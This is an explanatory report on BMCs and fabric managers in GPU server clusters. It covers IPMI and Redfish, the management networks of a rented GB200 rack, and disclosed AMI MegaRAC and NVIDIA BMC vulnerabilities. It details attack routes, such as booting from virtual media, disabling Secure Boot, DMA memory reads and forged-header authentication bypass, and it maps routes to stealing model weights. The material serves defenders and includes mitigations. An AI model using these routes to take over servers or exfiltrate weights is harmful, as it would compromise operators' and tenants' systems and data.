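# Baseboard management controllers and fabric managers in GPU server clusters

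## What are these management systems, and where do they sit in a GPU cluster?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, always-on computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, change its settings, reinstall its software and monitor its condition remotely. A fabric manager is software that discovers, routes and partitions a fabric, the high-speed network that connects the graphics processors (GPUs) companies use to train and run large AI models. A GPU cluster is a group of GPU servers, sometimes thousands of them, that work together, and it depends on both BMCs and fabric managers.

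The host is the main server that a BMC manages, with its processors, operating system and GPUs. Administrators can manage a host "in band" by logging in to its operating system while that system works. Out-of-band management uses a channel that does not depend on the host's operating system, usually the BMC. Fabric managers also mostly run outside the hosts, on network switches or on servers that the cluster's users never log in to, though single servers are an exception.

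### A second computer inside the server

CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted hardware components that operate separately from the server's operating system and firmware (the low-level software stored on a machine's chips) and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts, according to *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore. The operating system is usually Linux, although HPE's iLO 4 runs a real-time system called INTEGRITY. An account on the host does not let a user log in to the BMC, or vice versa.

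The chip is modest but has plenty of power for a web server and a remote screen. Many servers use one from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Its AST2600 has two small Arm Cortex-A7 cores and a still smaller Cortex-M3, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. ServeTheHome reports that the AST2600's successor, the AST2700, has four Cortex-A35 cores and two Cortex-M4s.

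Unlike other small chips in the server, the BMC runs on auxiliary, or standby, power, which flows whenever the server is plugged in. It boots and joins the network when the server is connected to mains power, before an administrator turns on the host and its firmware and operating system load. It keeps running after the host shuts down, and only cutting the mains stops it, as Moore notes. Security software on the host never runs on the BMC, and reinstalling the host's operating system does not change the BMC's flash.

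NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how administrators routinely use BMCs to read temperatures, fan speeds and power draw, push firmware updates and recover machines that no longer start. The BMC can also appear to the host as a keyboard, a screen and a USB drive, so an administrator can do most of what a person standing at the machine could do. To reinstall a server in another country, for example, an administrator attaches a disk image through the BMC and restarts the host, which boots from the image as if it were a local drive.

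### Three ways to reach it

On a server with a dedicated management port, the BMC has its own cable to its own switch port. Network administrators can put that switch port on a management network and write access rules for it alone.

Other servers share a network port between the BMC and the host, which saves a cable and a switch port. The BMC sends its traffic through the host's network card over an internal link, the Network Controller Sideband Interface (NC-SI), and the card sorts incoming packets by hardware address and virtual-network tag. The same access rules then cover both the BMC and the host, and Moore points out that those rules were written with the host in mind. Board designers often include both arrangements, and a management command can switch between them, so the BMC may not be using the dedicated port shown on a network diagram.

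The remaining path is the host interface, a channel inside the server through which the host can send commands to its own BMC. It lets an administrator who has logged in to the host read a sensor or repair the BMC's settings. The traditional version is a simple hardware channel known as KCS, which requires no password and accepts commands from any software with full rights on the host. Trusting that software was reasonable when the same people ran the host and the BMC, but it is much less so when a customer has rented the host.

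### IPMI and Redfish

Two standards define most of what travels over these paths. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which consists of short binary commands, each with a response. A command might read a sensor, restart the host, or set it to boot from the network next time. According to the specification, which Intel publishes, the same core messages work over the host interface, a serial line or a network, and only the format that wraps them changes. Version 2.0 added encryption and a way to carry the host's text console over the network.

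Redfish works more like a website, in that each part of the server (the system as a whole, its chassis, its network cards, its firmware versions) has an address in a tree. A program reads a part's state by fetching its address, and changes that state by sending new values in structured text. The industry standards body DMTF launched Redfish in 2015 to replace older protocols, and has since extended it from servers and storage to GPUs, power and cooling equipment.

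On paper, Redfish has succeeded IPMI. The four companies behind IPMI (Dell, HPE, NEC and Intel) stopped developing it in June 2020. Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) tells equipment makers to expect no further updates and to consider a more modern interface, such as Redfish. DMTF still revises Redfish several times a year, and its *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) dates from April.

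In practice, IPMI is still present. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the BMCs on its current network cards support both standards, and its manual for GB200 racks calls the out-of-band network "IPMI-net". Anyone securing a cluster in 2026 therefore has to consider IPMI, even though its authors have stopped working on it.

### Whose firmware it is

Servers with the same BMC chip can run quite different firmware. Dell makes iDRAC and HPE makes iLO for their own servers, and Supermicro also has its own firmware. American Megatrends International (AMI) writes MegaRAC and supplies it to many server makers. OpenBMC is an open-source Linux Foundation project backed by Intel, Microsoft, Google and Meta. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, the 2026 project behind Moore's talk, lists all five as affected products.

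These families increasingly overlap, mostly because more vendors are adopting OpenBMC. Larabel (2024), in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train*, reported that NVIDIA uses it on high-end AI servers, AMD on its reference motherboards and Supermicro on some of its platforms. Moore also lists Dell and the Chinese maker H3C as users. Even AMI based its newer product, MegaRAC OneTree, on OpenBMC.

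A server's brand is therefore a poor guide to the firmware it runs. NVIDIA, for example, seems to use both lines, since samples in its *Redfish APIs Support* show the DGX B300's Redfish interface returning fields labelled "Ami". Servers that share firmware also share its flaws. When NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in one BMC firmware package, AMI had to supply the fixes, and NVIDIA noted that the firmware was widely used across the industry.

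### What a GPU server adds

In a common design, eight GPUs sit on one large board, which NVIDIA sells as HGX and other companies build into their servers. The board has its own controller, the HGX management controller (HMC), which manages the GPUs under the BMC's control. Some NVIDIA manuals expand HMC as "host management controller", but the part does the same job.

Administrators still reach the GPU board through the BMC. To update any component on the GPU board of a DGX B300, an administrator sends the firmware to the BMC and names the whole board as the target. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for its DGX systems warns that restarting the BMC may also restart the HMC, briefly interrupting readings from the GPU board. Although the BMC stays visible when the server is off, Dell's *PowerEdge* support note says that iDRAC by design does not list the GPU board during that time, which can make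 firmware updates fail.

The other addition is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which NVIDIA sells as BlueField. Because the host's traffic has to pass through the card, whoever controls the DPU can enforce rules that the host cannot change. In what NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode, the DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host has no access to its management side. Administrators configure the DPU from outside through the card's own BMC. According to NVIDIA, that BMC's Redfish software comes from OpenBMC.

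NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200, a rack with 72 GPUs, describes 18 compute trays (thin servers with four GPUs each), and every tray has one BMC for the host and one for each of its two DPUs. The rack also has nine switch trays with one BMC each, which brings the total to 63 BMCs, almost one per GPU, not counting any HMCs.

### Two fabrics, several managers

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share it have to exchange data constantly. Over short distances they use NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink connects the GPUs within the server. In a GB200 rack, it connects all 72 GPUs through the switch trays and a backplane of copper cables. Traffic between servers or racks uses a second fabric, either InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or a fast form of Ethernet.

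NVIDIA Fabric Manager is the company's software for managing NVLink switches. On a single server it runs on the host, where Cisco's 2026 guide to the UCS C880A M8 GPU server tells the administrator to install it. In a GB200 rack it runs on the switch trays. NVIDIA's newer rack software, NMX, includes an interface called NMX-M that lets a cloud company's own software divide a rack among customers. A customer who rents a whole eight-GPU server may well run the NVLink manager themselves, but one who rents part of a rack has to rely on someone else to run it.

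InfiniBand needs a central subnet manager, the fabric manager in the strict sense, to assign addresses, routes and partitions. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) is a larger management product built around a subnet manager.

Ethernet has no direct equivalent, since its switches work out routes among themselves with standard protocols. Settings on the switches, or increasingly the network cards, keep customers apart. In a Supermicro design, each server has eight cards for GPU traffic and a separate DPU for storage and in-band management, so the DPU has no control over the GPU fabric. NVIDIA is changing this with its BlueField-4 generation, in which the DPU also controls the cards on the GPU fabric.

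### A rented rack, network by network

Suppose an AI developer, the tenant, rents a GB200 rack from a neocloud, an informal term for a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs. (Supermicro's *SuperCloud Director* uses the term for providers of GPU clouds that several customers share.) The operator is the organisation that runs the management systems, which in the simplest case is the neocloud itself. The rental is bare-metal, meaning the tenant gets whole physical servers and full control of their operating systems, with no hypervisor underneath (the software layer that divides a machine into virtual ones).

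NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* sets out the networks that such a rack needs. With the NVLink fabric itself added, they look like this:

| Network | What attaches to it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band management | BMCs of the compute trays, their DPUs and the switch trays | Power, firmware, sensors, consoles |
| In-band management | The two DPUs in each compute tray | Remote logins, software installation, job scheduling |
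| Front-end | The same two DPUs, on faster ports | The tenant's own network, the internet, remote storage |
| GPU fabric | Four network cards in each compute tray | Traffic between GPUs in different racks |
| NVLink | All 72 GPUs, through the switch trays | Traffic between GPUs in the same rack |
| NVLink management | Two slow ports on each switch tray | Control and monitoring of NVLink |

Some clusters add a separate fabric for storage. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for up to 576 DGX B300 servers, has one.

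These networks are not fully separate. In that reference design, in-band and out-of-band management share physical Ethernet equipment, and virtual networks keep them apart. The design gives ordinary users no direct access to the out-of-band ports, but this rule depends on configuration, which can be wrong. Some machines also need connections to two networks. The UFM servers connect directly to the InfiniBand switches, while the out-of-band network carries management traffic for the same fabric. In the GB200 design, each management server has one connection for its own BMC and another that gives its operating system direct access to all the other BMCs, so an intruder on such a server would be one network hop from every BMC in the rack.

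To see the pieces work together, it helps to follow a server into service. NVIDIA publishes open-source software for operators, the NVIDIA Infra Controller, which NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* presents as a way to make physical servers behave like cloud instances. The sequence in NVIDIA's *Overview* of the software runs roughly as follows:

1. The server gets mains power. Its BMC starts up and asks for a network address. The controller software looks the BMC up in a list of expected machines, which also holds the initial username and password.
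2. The software logs in through Redfish, takes an inventory, and works out from serial numbers which DPU sits in which host.
3. It sets the DPU to boot from the network, restarts it, and installs the operator's software on it.
4. It changes the host's settings so that the host boots through the DPU first, then restarts the host.
5. When a tenant takes the server, the chosen operating system arrives over the network.

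All of this happens before the tenant first logs in, and the first four steps don't depend on the host's operating system. The software then blocks the tenant's access to the BMC, while the operator keeps access. As NVIDIA advertises, one installation can do this for every tenant at a site. This is efficient, but it also concentrates a great deal of authority in one system.

### Where the model weights are

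A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training, so for many AI companies they are the most valuable thing in the data center. The weights reach a rented rack from remote storage through the DPU. The tenant may keep a copy on the drives in each tray to save time after a restart. The weights then pass through host memory into GPU memory, where they stay while the model runs. During training, the GPUs also exchange pieces of the weights, and updates to them, over both fabrics.

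Each of these places can hold most or all of a large model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. According to Lenovo's specifications, a compute tray of the GB300, the successor to the GB200, has 1.15 terabytes of GPU memory, 960 gigabytes of host memory and room for 32 terabytes of removable drives. The tray's GPU memory could just about hold the whole model, and its drives could hold more than thirty copies. The tenant controls the tray's operating system, while the operator controls its BMC, its DPUs and the software that determines which other GPUs it can reach.

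## What can someone who controls a BMC do to a GPU server?

Someone who controls a server's BMC can usually take over the host, though in most cases they have to restart it first. They can do much of this with the ordinary features that administrators use to install and repair servers. Reading the memory of a running host is harder, and researchers have mainly demonstrated it on older servers.

What someone can do also depends on the kind of control they have. An administrator account on the BMC gives access to the functions in its menus and interfaces. Someone who can run their own code on the BMC can access everything the chip connects to, including functions that its maker never meant to expose. An administrator normally needs a flaw in the BMC's firmware to run their own code on it.

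### Power, console and boot media

NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, part of the DGX B300 manual, lists five power actions, from an orderly shutdown to a hard reset. A hard reset restarts the server without letting the operating system save anything. Many servers work in step during a training run, so restarting one can halt the others until the job resumes from its last saved copy.

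This doesn't require a full administrator account. Moore compared the IPMI privilege levels that different vendors' firmware assigns to each command. Operator, one level below Administrator, was enough to control the power in 24 of 25 products and to choose the boot device in 25 of 26. Callback, the lowest level, was enough to use the host's text console in 19 of 22. These are the levels written in the firmware, and a device may enforce stricter ones in practice.

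The remote console gives access to the menus that appear before the operating system loads, but it doesn't bypass the host's login prompt. The B300's BMC can also record video, so it could capture whatever an administrator displays on the host's screen.

Someone who controls the BMC can also start the server from their own disk image, using the virtual boot media that administrators use to reinstall distant servers. NVIDIA's *SBIOS Settings* explains that on a B300, an administrator picks the virtual disk from a boot menu in the remote console. Cisco documents a one-time boot setting in Redfish for its GPU server. Whoever supplies the disk image has full control of the system that starts from it, and can read and copy any unencrypted drive in the server. The host's usual passwords offer no protection, because the operating system that checks them never starts.

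All of these are product features. A less obvious one on Dell's servers is that the BMC supplies small virtual disks that the host runs at startup, with high privilege, before any operating system loads. Moore points out that this is part of the shipped design, so an attacker who took over the BMC would also control the contents of those disks.

### Firmware settings

The host's firmware, often called the BIOS or UEFI, starts the processors and selects what to boot. On the B300, NVIDIA supports changing the firmware's settings and boot order through Redfish. The most important setting for security is probably Secure Boot, which makes the firmware reject boot software that lacks a trusted signature.

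Secure Boot is a weak defence against an attacker who can turn it off through the BMC, as some Lenovo servers allow. According to *PATCH*, a page in Lenovo's Redfish manual, an administrator can turn Secure Boot on or off this way, and the change takes effect at the next boot. Firmware makers often protect such settings by requiring proof that someone is physically at the machine, but on these servers the BMC supplies that proof itself.

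According to NVIDIA's documentation, the Secure Boot value that an administrator sets through a BlueField DPU's BMC similarly overrides the one in the DPU's firmware menu, after the DPU restarts twice. The setting applies to the DPU's operating system, not the host's, but an operator who relies on the DPU to enforce rules on a tenant also has to protect the DPU's BMC.

Some changes need no restart. Moore found that six vendors ship commands that pass values directly to control registers on AMD processors, including those for power limits, temperature control and memory speed. The firmware requires only User privilege, the level for reading sensors, and doesn't filter the values. Someone with a User-level account could presumably slow a server down without logging in to it.

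Moore catalogued 1,498 entries for IPMI commands that reach the host, across 19 vendors. The largest group, with 460, covers power, consoles and virtual media. Another 405 change firmware settings or boot control, and 381 read the host's state, such as crash records. The remaining 252 reach the host's processors, memory or firmware flash directly, and they come with the product even though most administrators will never use them.

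### NVIDIA's attack on AMI firmware

The host's firmware sits in a flash chip on the motherboard. Administrators can update it through the BMC, and a signature check should normally reject any image that doesn't come from the maker. An attacker who can write to the chip outside that process can change what the server does before any operating system loads. NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team showed that a BMC could write to the chip this way.

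In *Breaking BMC*, a 2023 talk at the DEF CON security conference, Tereshkin and Zabrocki described finding the flaws in AMI MegaRAC while testing NVIDIA hardware. They started with no knowledge of the BMC, which had IPMI enabled, and chained together about a dozen bugs to place an implant in the server's flash that survives restarts.

NVIDIA later published a fuller account. The team had no source code, so it took a firmware image from a device and reverse engineered it, working out from the compiled program how the software behaved. Besides finding the 18 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, it wrote nine working exploits. (Eclypsium, a firmware security company, has separately reported flaws in MegaRAC.)

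Several of the flaws helped an attacker get in:

- **Leaked password hashes.** IPMI's login process gives out a hash, a scrambled value derived from the password, to anyone who supplies a valid username. This weakness has been public since 2013. An attacker can then test guesses against the hash without contacting the BMC again.
- **Guessable usernames.** The firmware compared usernames character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. Guesses that were partly right took slightly longer to reject, so the team could work out valid names by timing the replies.
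- **An overflow before login.** Code that handled logging during a login attempt copied unchecked input into a fixed amount of memory. Input that was too long overwrote what came next, and the team used this to run its own code on the BMC without an account.

The overflow was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked protections that have long been standard on ordinary computers. It let the processor run data on the stack (a program's working memory) as code. It had no stack cookies, which are marker values that reveal an overflow before it does harm, and no address space layout randomization, which moves programs to unpredictable places in memory. It also lacked control flow integrity, which limits where a program can jump, and sandboxing, which confines a program that an attacker has taken over.

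INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar overflow in the BMC of the DGX H100, one of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. An attacker could exploit it without logging in, and it has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed it in BMC firmware 23.08.18. The entry appeared about five weeks after the DEF CON talk, so it may well describe the same bug.

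Other flaws gave anyone with an ordinary BMC login much deeper access. The BMC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys with them, and one programming interface let the team query the whole database. Another interface let a logged-in user read and write any part of the memory of the BMC's IPMI program. The team used it to turn on a hidden file download function, then exploited a flaw in how the firmware checked file paths to download the BMC's own password file. These functions were on by default.

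### From the BMC to the host

With full access to the BMC, the NVIDIA team turned to the host. It tried two routes successfully and described a third:

1. **Through the console.** The team used the remote console to change the parameters that the bootloader passes to the operating system. This gave it a command line on the host without any host username or password. Secure Boot was off on this machine.
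2. **Through the firmware settings.** Had Secure Boot been on, NVIDIA notes, an attacker could have used the BMC to turn it off in the firmware settings, provided that no password protected them. NVIDIA doesn't report testing this one.
3. **Through the flash.** The team found an interface that let the BMC read and write the host's firmware flash directly. It changed the stored settings there and disabled Secure Boot, which it tested and confirmed.

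The host's disk was also unencrypted, so the team could read it once they had a command line. They found old firmware update files there, including the original BMC firmware, which helped them study the system further.

The easy path therefore worked only because Secure Boot was off, the disk was unencrypted and the firmware settings had no effective password. An operator can change all three, and a bare-metal tenant can at least encrypt the disk. But a firmware password might not stop an attacker who writes directly to the flash chip, because that bypasses the password-protected menu.

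An attacker who uses the console needs only the BMC's own features and a host that allows changes at boot. An AMI patch can close the unwanted flash interface, but removing the console would take away one of the main reasons to have a BMC.

Hardware can also protect the flash. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes designs that place a separate chip between the flash and every device that uses it, including the BMC. The chip can then inspect each attempt to read or write. Intel, Google, Microsoft and AMI all have versions of this design. On a server where such a chip is working, the NVIDIA team's route through the flash should fail, but the route through the console might still work.

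### Reading a running host's memory

Some BMCs can also read and write the host's memory while the host keeps running, which none of the actions described so far allow. They do this through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device reach the host's memory without going through the host's processor. The operating system doesn't detect this.

The clearest demonstration is on HPE's iLO 4, the BMC in two older generations of HPE servers. *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes how researchers at the French security company Synacktiv used a flaw in the BMC's web server to install modified firmware, which required restarting only the BMC. The new firmware exposed the chip's existing DMA ability over the network, and the researchers connected it to PCILeech, a public tool for attacks on memory. The tool took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to search the memory of a running Linux server, find the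 kernel (the core of the operating system) and insert new code into it.

The product already had the hardware ability, but an outside attacker needed a firmware flaw to reach it. The attacker's code got into the kernel without a password or a reboot, and from there it can do anything the host can do.

In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used the same ability to undo an attack by NotPetya, malware from 2017 that encrypts parts of a computer's disk. They infected a Windows 10 server, knowing that the encryption key would stay in memory afterwards. They read the 32-byte key through the BMC in about 0.3 seconds, then altered the malware in memory so that it decrypted what it had encrypted. The same method could work on the key of a legitimate disk encryption system, because many such systems keep the key in host memory while the disk is in use.

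These results don't transfer easily to current GPU servers. In another 2026 talk, Moore treats memory access as proven on HPE's BMCs but still in progress on ASPEED chips. On the AST2500, the BMC can reach only the first 4 gibibytes of host memory, less than half a percent of what a GB300 compute tray has. The newer AST2600 can write to any address over one internal channel but can't read through it. Writing may be enough, since an attacker who can change the kernel can make the host do the reading. Moore describes this way of running code on the host as very close to working on Supermicro servers, and runZero is withholding technical details while vendors prepare fixes.

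The main obstacle is the IOMMU (called VT-d on Intel processors), a unit in the host's processor that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. The host's operating system can set it up so that the BMC can reach only the small area it needs. In a talk about getting around these controls, Moore says that they "can actually matter", but also lists ways to make a host start with the IOMMU off by changing the host's firmware or settings. That requires a restart, and a tenant could check afterwards whether the protection is still on.

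### From the BMC to the GPU board

The BMC and the HMC are on separate trays in a DGX B200, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*. The BMC has authority over the HMC, but an HMC can limit the BMC's access by accepting only a fixed set of requests.

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that broke this boundary on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states that a BMC administrator could also gain administrator access to the HMC. The possible results include running code on the HMC, reading information and altering data.

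According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), the flaw belongs to a class in which a product gives an internal component the wrong level of debug access. Engineers use debug interfaces, often with several levels of access, to inspect and control a chip during development. A defender reviewing a similar design would look for debug functions on the GPU board that the BMC can still reach after the server ships.

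The severity score is a moderate 6.7 out of 10, largely because an attacker must already be an administrator of the BMC, but the attack is rated as simple for someone with that access. In an assessment included in the GCVE entry, CISA rated the technical impact as total and recorded no known exploitation as of September 2025. The affected versions appear to be early, since one is a development release for the GB300 and the B300 version is numbered 0.6. In its *Security Bulletin* (2025), NVIDIA tells customers to install an update that fixes the flaw.

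It's unclear how much the flaw helps an attacker, because the BMC already has legitimate power over the GPU board. According to Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, an HMC update sent through the BMC on GB300 racks automatically includes firmware for the processors and GPUs. Signature checks should prevent an attacker from using this route to install altered GPU firmware. Administrator access to the HMC might let the attacker bypass some checks, or it might only let them disrupt the GPUs. NVIDIA hasn't said which, and no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a BMC or HMC reading model weights from GPU memory.

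### Four places where the weights lie

Suppose an intruder controls the BMC of one GB300 compute tray, where a tenant is running a model with one terabyte of weights. The tenant has also kept a copy of the weights on the tray's drives, so the intruder can look for them in four places.

| Where the weights are | Route from the BMC | What could block it | Host restart needed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
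| Local drives | Boot another system, or change the boot parameters | Disk encryption with a key the intruder can't get | Yes | NVIDIA reached an unencrypted disk; theft of weights is inferred |
| Network storage | Take the host's storage credentials, or control the host | Short-lived credentials; checks on the host before access | Depends on the route | Inferred |
| Host memory | DMA | IOMMU; memory encryption | No | Demonstrated on HPE iLO 4; incomplete on ASPEED chips |
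| GPU memory | Control the host, or possibly the HMC | GPU memory protection; firmware signature checks | Usually | Inferred |

The local drives are the easiest target. The intruder can restart the tray from a virtual disk, and the operating system on that disk can copy model weights from the drives over the host's fast network, if the network's rules allow it. Secure Boot may not help much even when it stays on, since most servers accept the signatures on common Linux installers.

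Disk encryption helps, but its protection depends on how the server gets the key. If the drive unlocks automatically at every start, an intruder who changes the boot parameters may be able to read its contents. It is safer for the server or a separate system to release the key only after checking that the boot software and its settings haven't changed.

The BMC can't reach network storage directly because it isn't connected to that network, but the host is connected and logs in with some form of credential. An intruder can take the credential after a restart if it is on an unencrypted drive, but needs DMA or control of the running host if it is only in memory. A request made with the stolen credential looks like a normal request from the tenant, unless the storage system also checks where it comes from.

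Copying a model's weights out of host memory through the BMC can be slow. Synacktiv read about one megabyte per second, and at that rate a terabyte would take more than eleven days. The weights may also be in host memory only briefly, on their way to the GPUs. A disk key or storage password is a much better target because it can be read in under a second and gives access to a full copy of the model elsewhere. An intruder who can write to memory could also insert code into the kernel, as Synacktiv did, and then copy the weights at the host's speed.

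GPU memory is the hardest of the four. A restart clears it, so booting another system destroys the copy of the weights that the intruder wants. But the tenant's software will normally reload the weights once the server is back up, and an intruder who used the restart to alter the host could then read them from GPU memory through the ordinary driver. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having processors and GPUs shield their memory even from the machine's administrators.

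Most of these routes therefore involve a restart, which the tenant can see because the job stops. But the tenant and operator may not investigate, because servers in a large cluster fail and restart for many reasons other than an attack. The BMC keeps some of the records that would help to distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure. The B300's manual lists erasing logs among the BMC's functions, so a tenant or operator who wants reliable evidence of a restart needs to keep a copy somewhere the BMC can't change.

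## How did the AMI MegaRAC flaws reported by Eclypsium work?

Eclypsium, like NVIDIA's researchers, found ways into AMI MegaRAC. Its *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, from March 2025, was the third in a series of disclosures covering eight flaws in the firmware. The most serious flaw let anyone who could reach a BMC's Redfish interface create an administrator account without a password. One of the affected machines is an eight-GPU server for training AI models.

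Eclypsium sells products that look for vulnerable firmware, and its posts about these flaws promote those products, so it has a commercial reason to overstate the danger. But AMI itself reproduced the first findings and later released patches. It also gave the 2025 flaw the maximum severity score in the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025).

### The leaked source code

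Eclypsium's research began with leaked AMI material, which IT Brew's *Remote-management chips in millions of machines have maximum severity vulnerabilities* (2023) traces to a 2021 attack on Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of servers and motherboards. Gigabyte uses AMI's firmware and had some of its source code. The attackers, a ransomware group, put the stolen files online.

Eclypsium heard about the leak in August 2022. *BMC&C: Lights Out Forever*, its July 2023 disclosure, explains why few others may have studied the files despite their being online for more than a year. The attackers had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, so Eclypsium's researchers had to guess its name. The connection was also so unreliable that they wrote a script to finish the download. They then looked for flaws in case criminals were doing the same, starting with Redfish because an attacker can reach it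 over a network.

With the leaked source code, Eclypsium developed working attack code within hours. But the company points out that AMI doesn't encrypt its firmware images, so anyone can recover enough of the program from an ordinary image to find the same flaws. NVIDIA's team worked that way, and Eclypsium's own account of the 2025 flaw is based on decompiled firmware. Keeping the source code secret would therefore have slowed a capable attacker, but probably not by much.

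### December 2022: five flaws

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) described three flaws in December 2022. Eclypsium added two more in January 2023, after giving AMI extra time to prepare fixes. The scores below use CVSS, a common severity scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Design error | What an attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-40259 | Redfish passes text from a web request to the BMC's command line | Any account, even at the lowest level | 9.9 |
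| CVE-2022-40242 | A built-in superuser account has a default password | Access to the BMC's remote login | 8.3 |
| CVE-2022-26872 | The password reset doesn't check who is setting the new password | A username, and good timing | 8.3 |
| CVE-2022-2827 | The password reset reveals whether a username exists | Network access | 7.5 |
| CVE-2022-40258 | The BMC stores passwords as weak hashes | A stolen password file | 5.3 |

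The researchers found the worst of the five flaws by searching the code for places where the firmware runs operating system commands, then keeping only those that a user's request could reach. The only one left was in Redfish, which inserted part of the requested address into a command without checking that the text was harmless. An attacker could put their own command in that part of the address, and the BMC would run it with full rights. This very old kind of mistake is called command injection, and defenders can look for it by tracing how the code uses text from outside.

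The attacker needed an account, but Callback, the lowest IPMI privilege level, was enough. Privilege levels are supposed to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they barely limited it here.

One of the flaws was a default password for the superuser account. Eclypsium found the password's hash in the firmware, cracked it, and then found people mentioning the same password online as far back as 2014. Some devices may have the account disabled.

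Exploiting the reset flaw would take more luck. On devices set up to send email, a user who forgets a password receives a one-time code. After the user entered the code, the firmware didn't check that the new password came from that user's session, so an attacker who knew the username and got the timing right could set the password instead. The attacker would probably first have to trick the user into requesting a reset.

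An attacker can exploit the hashing flaw only after obtaining the password hashes. Systems normally add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that identical passwords produce different hashes. Older MegaRAC devices used the same salt for every password and an outdated hash function, MD5. An attacker could hash each guess once and compare the result with every stored hash. Newer devices use a stronger function and a separate salt for each password.

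These flaws are more dangerous together. An attacker could use the reset function to find a valid username, guess its password, and then use the Redfish flaw to take over the BMC.

Eclypsium also found an outdated copy of qDecoder, an open-source library that handles web requests. qDecoder's developers had fixed a flaw in June 2022, but the MegaRAC build that Eclypsium examined didn't include the fix. AMI inherits flaws from its suppliers, as server makers do from AMI.

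### July 2023: a request that pretends to come from inside

The 2023 flaws involve the host interface, a small internal network between the host and the BMC over which MegaRAC offers Redfish. A server maker can require a username and password on this interface or choose a "No Auth" setting, which makes the BMC accept requests without a login if they come from the internal network.

That setting is safe only if the BMC can reliably tell internal requests from outside ones. MegaRAC relied on HTTP headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request and mostly written by the sender's software. According to Eclypsium, an attacker elsewhere on the network could forge certain headers to make the BMC treat an outside request as internal, a flaw tracked as CVE-2023-34329. On a server with "No Auth" switched on, the attacker could then use Redfish as an administrator would, for example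 to create a new account.

The companion flaw, CVE-2023-34330, is a development tool that AMI left in the product. It lets a program send code to the BMC, which runs it with full rights. Developers can use it to test changes without rebuilding the firmware. The tool should not be present on a production server, but it was on by default and available over the host interface.

Eclypsium rated the forged-header flaw 9.1 and the development-tool flaw 8.2, but rated the two together 10. The forged header makes an outsider appear to be inside, and the development tool then runs whatever code the outsider sends. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2023), a government alert published four days after the disclosure, describes the same combination.

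If the server maker hadn't chosen "No Auth", the combined attack would first require a BMC account, although one with the lowest privileges would be enough.

Software on the host didn't need to forge anything, because its requests really came from inside. With "No Auth" on, an intruder on the host could run code on the BMC without a BMC password, even if the BMC's network cable was unplugged. A bare-metal tenant has the same access to the host by design, which is why Eclypsium connected these flaws to Cloudborne, its earlier work on attacks between cloud customers.

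### March 2025: almost the same flaw again

AMI patched the forged-header flaw. While building on that research, Eclypsium found another way to achieve the same result, now known as CVE-2024-54085. AMI published it on 11 March 2025. The firmware handled a request roughly like this:

1. The request reaches the BMC's web server, which passes it to the Redfish program. The web server adds a header with the BMC address that the request was sent to.
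2. The Redfish program compares that address with a stored one that belongs to the host interface.
3. If the two match, the program concludes that the request came from the host.
4. If the host interface is on and permits access without a login, the program skips the login.

This was unsafe because a sender could include the same header in the original request. The web server kept the sender's text and added its own value to it. The Redfish program then read the sender's part, so it relied on the sender's own claim about where the request came from. The stored address was a default value, so an attacker didn't have to guess it.

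A defender can recognise the same pattern in other products. When one program relies on a header that another is supposed to add, the program that adds it must first delete any copy that came from outside. Judging a request's source by the network interface it arrived on is safer, because the sender can't rewrite that. If the host interface always requires a password, an attacker gains little by pretending to be the host.

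In both the 2023 flaw and the one disclosed nearly two years later, in 2025, a header made the BMC treat an outside request as internal and skip the login. Eclypsium states that the earlier patch fixed the 2023 flaw. Because the new flaw lies where several internal components meet, the company hadn't determined whether it came from an incomplete fix or from a change elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* also reported the question as open.

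### What Eclypsium tested

Eclypsium confirmed the 2025 flaw on products from three makers, but the evidence is not equally strong for each.

| Device | Firmware version | How Eclypsium tested it |
|---|---|---|
| HPE Cray XD670 | 1.09 and 1.13 | On a physical server and in an emulator |
| HPE Cray XD670 | 1.17 | In an emulator |
| Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U | 1.2.27 | In an emulator |
| An ASRock Rack device | Not given | By reading the code only |

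An emulator runs the BMC's firmware on an ordinary computer. This is a good way to test a flaw in program logic, because such a flaw shouldn't depend much on the hardware, but a test on a real server is more convincing. For ASRock Rack, the researchers found the faulty code but didn't run it.

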